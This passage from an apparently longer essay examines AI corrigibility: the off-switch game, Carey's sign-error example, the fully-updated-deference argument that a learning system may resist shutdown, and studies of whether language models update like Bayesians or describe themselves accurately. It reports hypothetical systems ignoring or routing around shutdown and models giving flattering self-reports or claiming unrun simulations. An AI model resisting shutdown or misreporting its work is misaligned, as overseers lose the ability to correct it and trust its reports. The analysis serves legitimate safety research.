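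The system with the two approval rates shows how a bad prior can remove this protection. Suppose it is considering replacing the current setting. The change is worth +1 if people approve of the current setting 60% of the time and −5 if they approve 90% of the time. At the true rate of 70%, it is worth −1. The people in charge know the true value and make the right decision 95% of the time. (This is a simpler kind of error than the one in the paper, where mistakes are rarer when more is at stake.) Let q be the system's probability for 90%. Then

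value of acting = 1 − 6q

value of waiting = 0.95 − 1.2q

At the start, q is 1/2. Acting is then worth −2 and waiting is worth 0.35, so the system waits. It stops waiting once q falls below about 1%. After 100 observations, q is about one in 540,000, so the system makes the change and loses 1. If it had waited, the person in charge would probably have stopped it, and the expected loss would have been 0.05.

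The system could treat an order to stop as evidence. Such an order is 19 times as likely if the change is bad as if it is good, so it divides the odds that the change is good by 19. After 100 observations, three people would have to object independently before the system preferred to wait for another opinion. After 1,000 observations, 44 people would have to object. The system becomes harder to correct as it collects more evidence, even though none of the answers it considers is right.

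Making the system less confident across the board would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate a robot whose uncertainty about a customer's preferences differs from what the evidence warrants. They find that extra uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but reduces its usefulness, and that the reduction is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. They conclude that designers need to represent the uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct" and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In the example, though, the system correctly calculates its uncertainty from its prior and the data, and the error lies in what the prior allows.

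### Robots that are missing something people care about

Milli and colleagues first show that if a person sometimes errs, a robot with a correct model does better on average by acting on its best estimate of the person's preferences than by following every order. As the robot learns, it obeys less, and in the limit it follows only the orders that are actually best for the person.

They then give the robot a wrong model. In their simulations, the person chooses among ten actions, and the robot either lacks some of the features that matter to the person or considers extra ones that don't. Extra features make the robot more obedient than it would be with the true model, but it still eventually gains as much as possible from its independence. A robot with missing features is less obedient than it should be and can do worse than one that simply follows orders.

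One reason is that an order can look mistaken under every set of preferences the robot can represent. In one of the paper's examples, the robot scores outcomes on two features, and three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weighting of the two features makes (0, 0) better than both of the others, so the robot won't follow an order to take that action. If the person chose it because of a third feature, the robot can't represent that reason and treats the order as a mistake.

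Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. A robot that uses the single most likely estimate of the person's preferences should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, because some set of preferences usually makes that order best. So the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order had been its only evidence. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing features, and it obeys every order from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. The test goes beyond Bayesian conditioning, much as Dawid did when he advised forecasters to replace probabilities that clearly weren't working.

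Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that such checks leave a system just as resistant to correction when it has another kind of error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's main example, a person's values depend on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1, so the risky action is slightly better if θ is 0 and disastrous if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the system to calculate the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. The system's beliefs don't allow for this possibility.

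A system with the error prefers the risky action whatever the value of θ. It therefore treats an order for the safe action as a slip, equally likely under both values, and its odds for θ stay even. It is as uncertain about θ as it could be, but it doesn't defer, because θ no longer affects its decision. The system does harm 5% of the time, losing 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person's expected result is negative whatever orders they give.

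A shutdown button that the system can ignore doesn't help, since the faulty system ignores it. If the programmers instead hard-code the system to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. This is worth 1 if the system works and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But if the system can take a route that avoids the button, the faulty version will take it, and the expected result is negative again. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something small enough to verify, such as one correctly written module, instead of on an entire prior and reward function being free of errors.

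### After the system has learned all it can

Deference based on uncertainty may not last even in a system without such errors. The article *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI system that believes one of three possible goals is the true one and that people know which. When it starts to pursue one of them and sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, it concludes that it has the wrong goal and that people will advance the right one if it lets them switch it off.

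But the system can do better by avoiding shutdown, learning the true goal by observing people, and then pursuing that goal more effectively than they could. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, and if it foresees this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the article as a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had mentioned the same limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information about U, and they note that with other sources, a robot might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide.

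This wouldn't matter if the system were sure to learn the right values. According to the article, nobody knows how to write a prior that would lead a system to the right values, even with all the evidence it could collect. The article favors a system that shares this worry and has "some nontrivially-structured recursive belief about one's own flawedness".

Lévy's theorem implies that if unlimited data would settle which values are right, a Bayesian AI system with a countably additive prior can't believe that its updating will eventually lead it to the wrong ones. The system can still doubt its present opinion, and this doubt may keep it deferential for a long time if it learns slowly and mistakes would do serious harm.

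If data can't settle the question, the theorem allows lasting doubt, but that doubt may not lead to deference either. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a system with uncertainty it can't resolve will act on the average of its remaining hypotheses, as if that average were a fixed goal. If it can't tell whether paperclips or staples are valuable, it may fill half the universe with each, which scores better on average than anything people would plausibly do. An order to shut down gives it no reason to stop, because by assumption no observation can resolve its uncertainty. The merely finitely additive mixture with weights 0.99 and 0.01 has the same defect, since a shutdown order is finite data, which can't change the weights.

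To support deference, a system's doubt must therefore respond to what people do but persist through everything else the system learns. A system could have such a doubt if people always knew something relevant that it couldn't find out without asking them. "The Off-Switch Game" assumes that they do, but a system that is very good at observing human behaviour might not need to ask.

### Whether language models update like Bayesians

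These results concern a system that already aims at what people value. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this "a difficult open problem". Today's language models get their dispositions from training on text and feedback, and nobody writes down a prior over human values for them. The theorem's relevance to them depends partly on whether their predictions change as a Bayesian's would.

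One test uses the martingale property from the proof of Lévy's theorem. The tester gives a model a series of coin tosses and lets it continue the series. If the model is a Bayesian that treats the order of the tosses as irrelevant, its prediction after adding some tosses of its own should equal, on average, its prediction before. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found in three experiments that language models violate this condition, and that their uncertainty doesn't shrink with more data the way a Bayesian's would. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same condition directly to a model's probabilities for the next outcome, which avoids estimating them from samples.

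Lévy's theorem doesn't apply to a model whose predictions drift in this way, but the drift doesn't make the model modest, because it isn't doubt about anything.

A later paper, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), tested models from five families before any training to act as assistants and found that the larger and more capable ones updated their beliefs more coherently. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in strategic games, models' updates become less coherent as the interaction gets longer.

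Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) make the most demanding comparison between models and an ideal Bayesian in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They invented fictional worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, so that models couldn't rely on facts from their training. Each model received a prior, the exact probabilities of every experimental result and the results so far, and had to report a posterior. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' final probability for the right class was, on average, more than 30 percentage points below the ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact posterior. In a harder version without an exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal Bayesian once it could run code. Without code, models identified the need for a simulation but sometimes reported results from one they hadn't run.

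These models can therefore do the Bayesian's calculations. But the experiment supplied the prior and the probabilities, and the true class was always among the eight, so it didn't test what a model does when none of the hypotheses is true. That was the problem in the approval-rate example, where a model that calculated the posterior perfectly would reach the same odds of 540,000 to 1.

Filbry and colleagues also asked models for probabilities of related events, such as two forecasts that can't both come true. When they asked in separate conversations, more than half of the sets of answers were incoherent for nearly every model and type of question. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were incoherent in only 10% of cases and the smaller Gemma model's in one case out of 30. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that separate conversations share no lasting record.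 So it is unclear whether a deployed model has one state of opinion to which Belot's charge could apply, or a new one in each conversation.

### What language models know about their own dispositions

People could still ask a model whether its values are reliable. The answer is useful only if the model has some information about its own dispositions, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reviews the more favourable results. In 2025 Felix Binder and colleagues reported that models predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on records of that behaviour. The same year Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on insecure code could describe the code it writes as insecure, although nobody had trained it to describe itself.

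*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked whether a model's descriptions of itself are about that particular model or about AI assistants in general. The researchers measured twelve models on nine evaluations, including how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means no relation.

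| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model predicts itself from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model predicts itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model sees the same questions and predicts "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models see the same questions and predict themselves | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models, without asking anyone | 0.53 |

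The answers were no worse when the question wasn't about the model itself, and other models' statements about themselves predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own did. The one consistent effect of asking about the model itself was more flattering answers. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. Larger models weren't detectably better at describing themselves, though the uncertainty is wide enough that they could be slightly better.

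Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped it describe the behaviour those records covered. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it used to behave. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, had more success with questions such as whether a change to the prompt would change the model's answer. Reinforcement learning made models from three families better at answering these questions, with some transfer to new tasks, but the improvement didn't consistently seem to come from access to the model's own decision process. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared what 25 models reported about their traits with the advice they gave in 2,300 everyday situations, and found a considerable gap.

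A model's statement that its values are sound is therefore weak evidence that they are. A statement that they may be flawed is also weak evidence, since it could just as easily reflect what people write about AI assistants in general. Gong and colleagues' complaint about doubts that never affect a decision can apply here too, because a model can express doubt in every conversation and still act as a fully confident one would.

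Developers also have reasons to doubt that a model's learned values are reliable. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. It adds that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions the company observed in evaluations and internal use of its Claude models.

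OpenAI wants its models to follow a ranked set of instructions from the company, developers and users, even where some people would disagree with the result, and not to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own. Like Carey's hard-coded shutdown, this is meant to work even if the model never doubts its own values. But the models learn to follow the ranking through the same kind of training that OpenAI says can go wrong, whereas Carey wanted shutdown to depend on a module that people could check separately.
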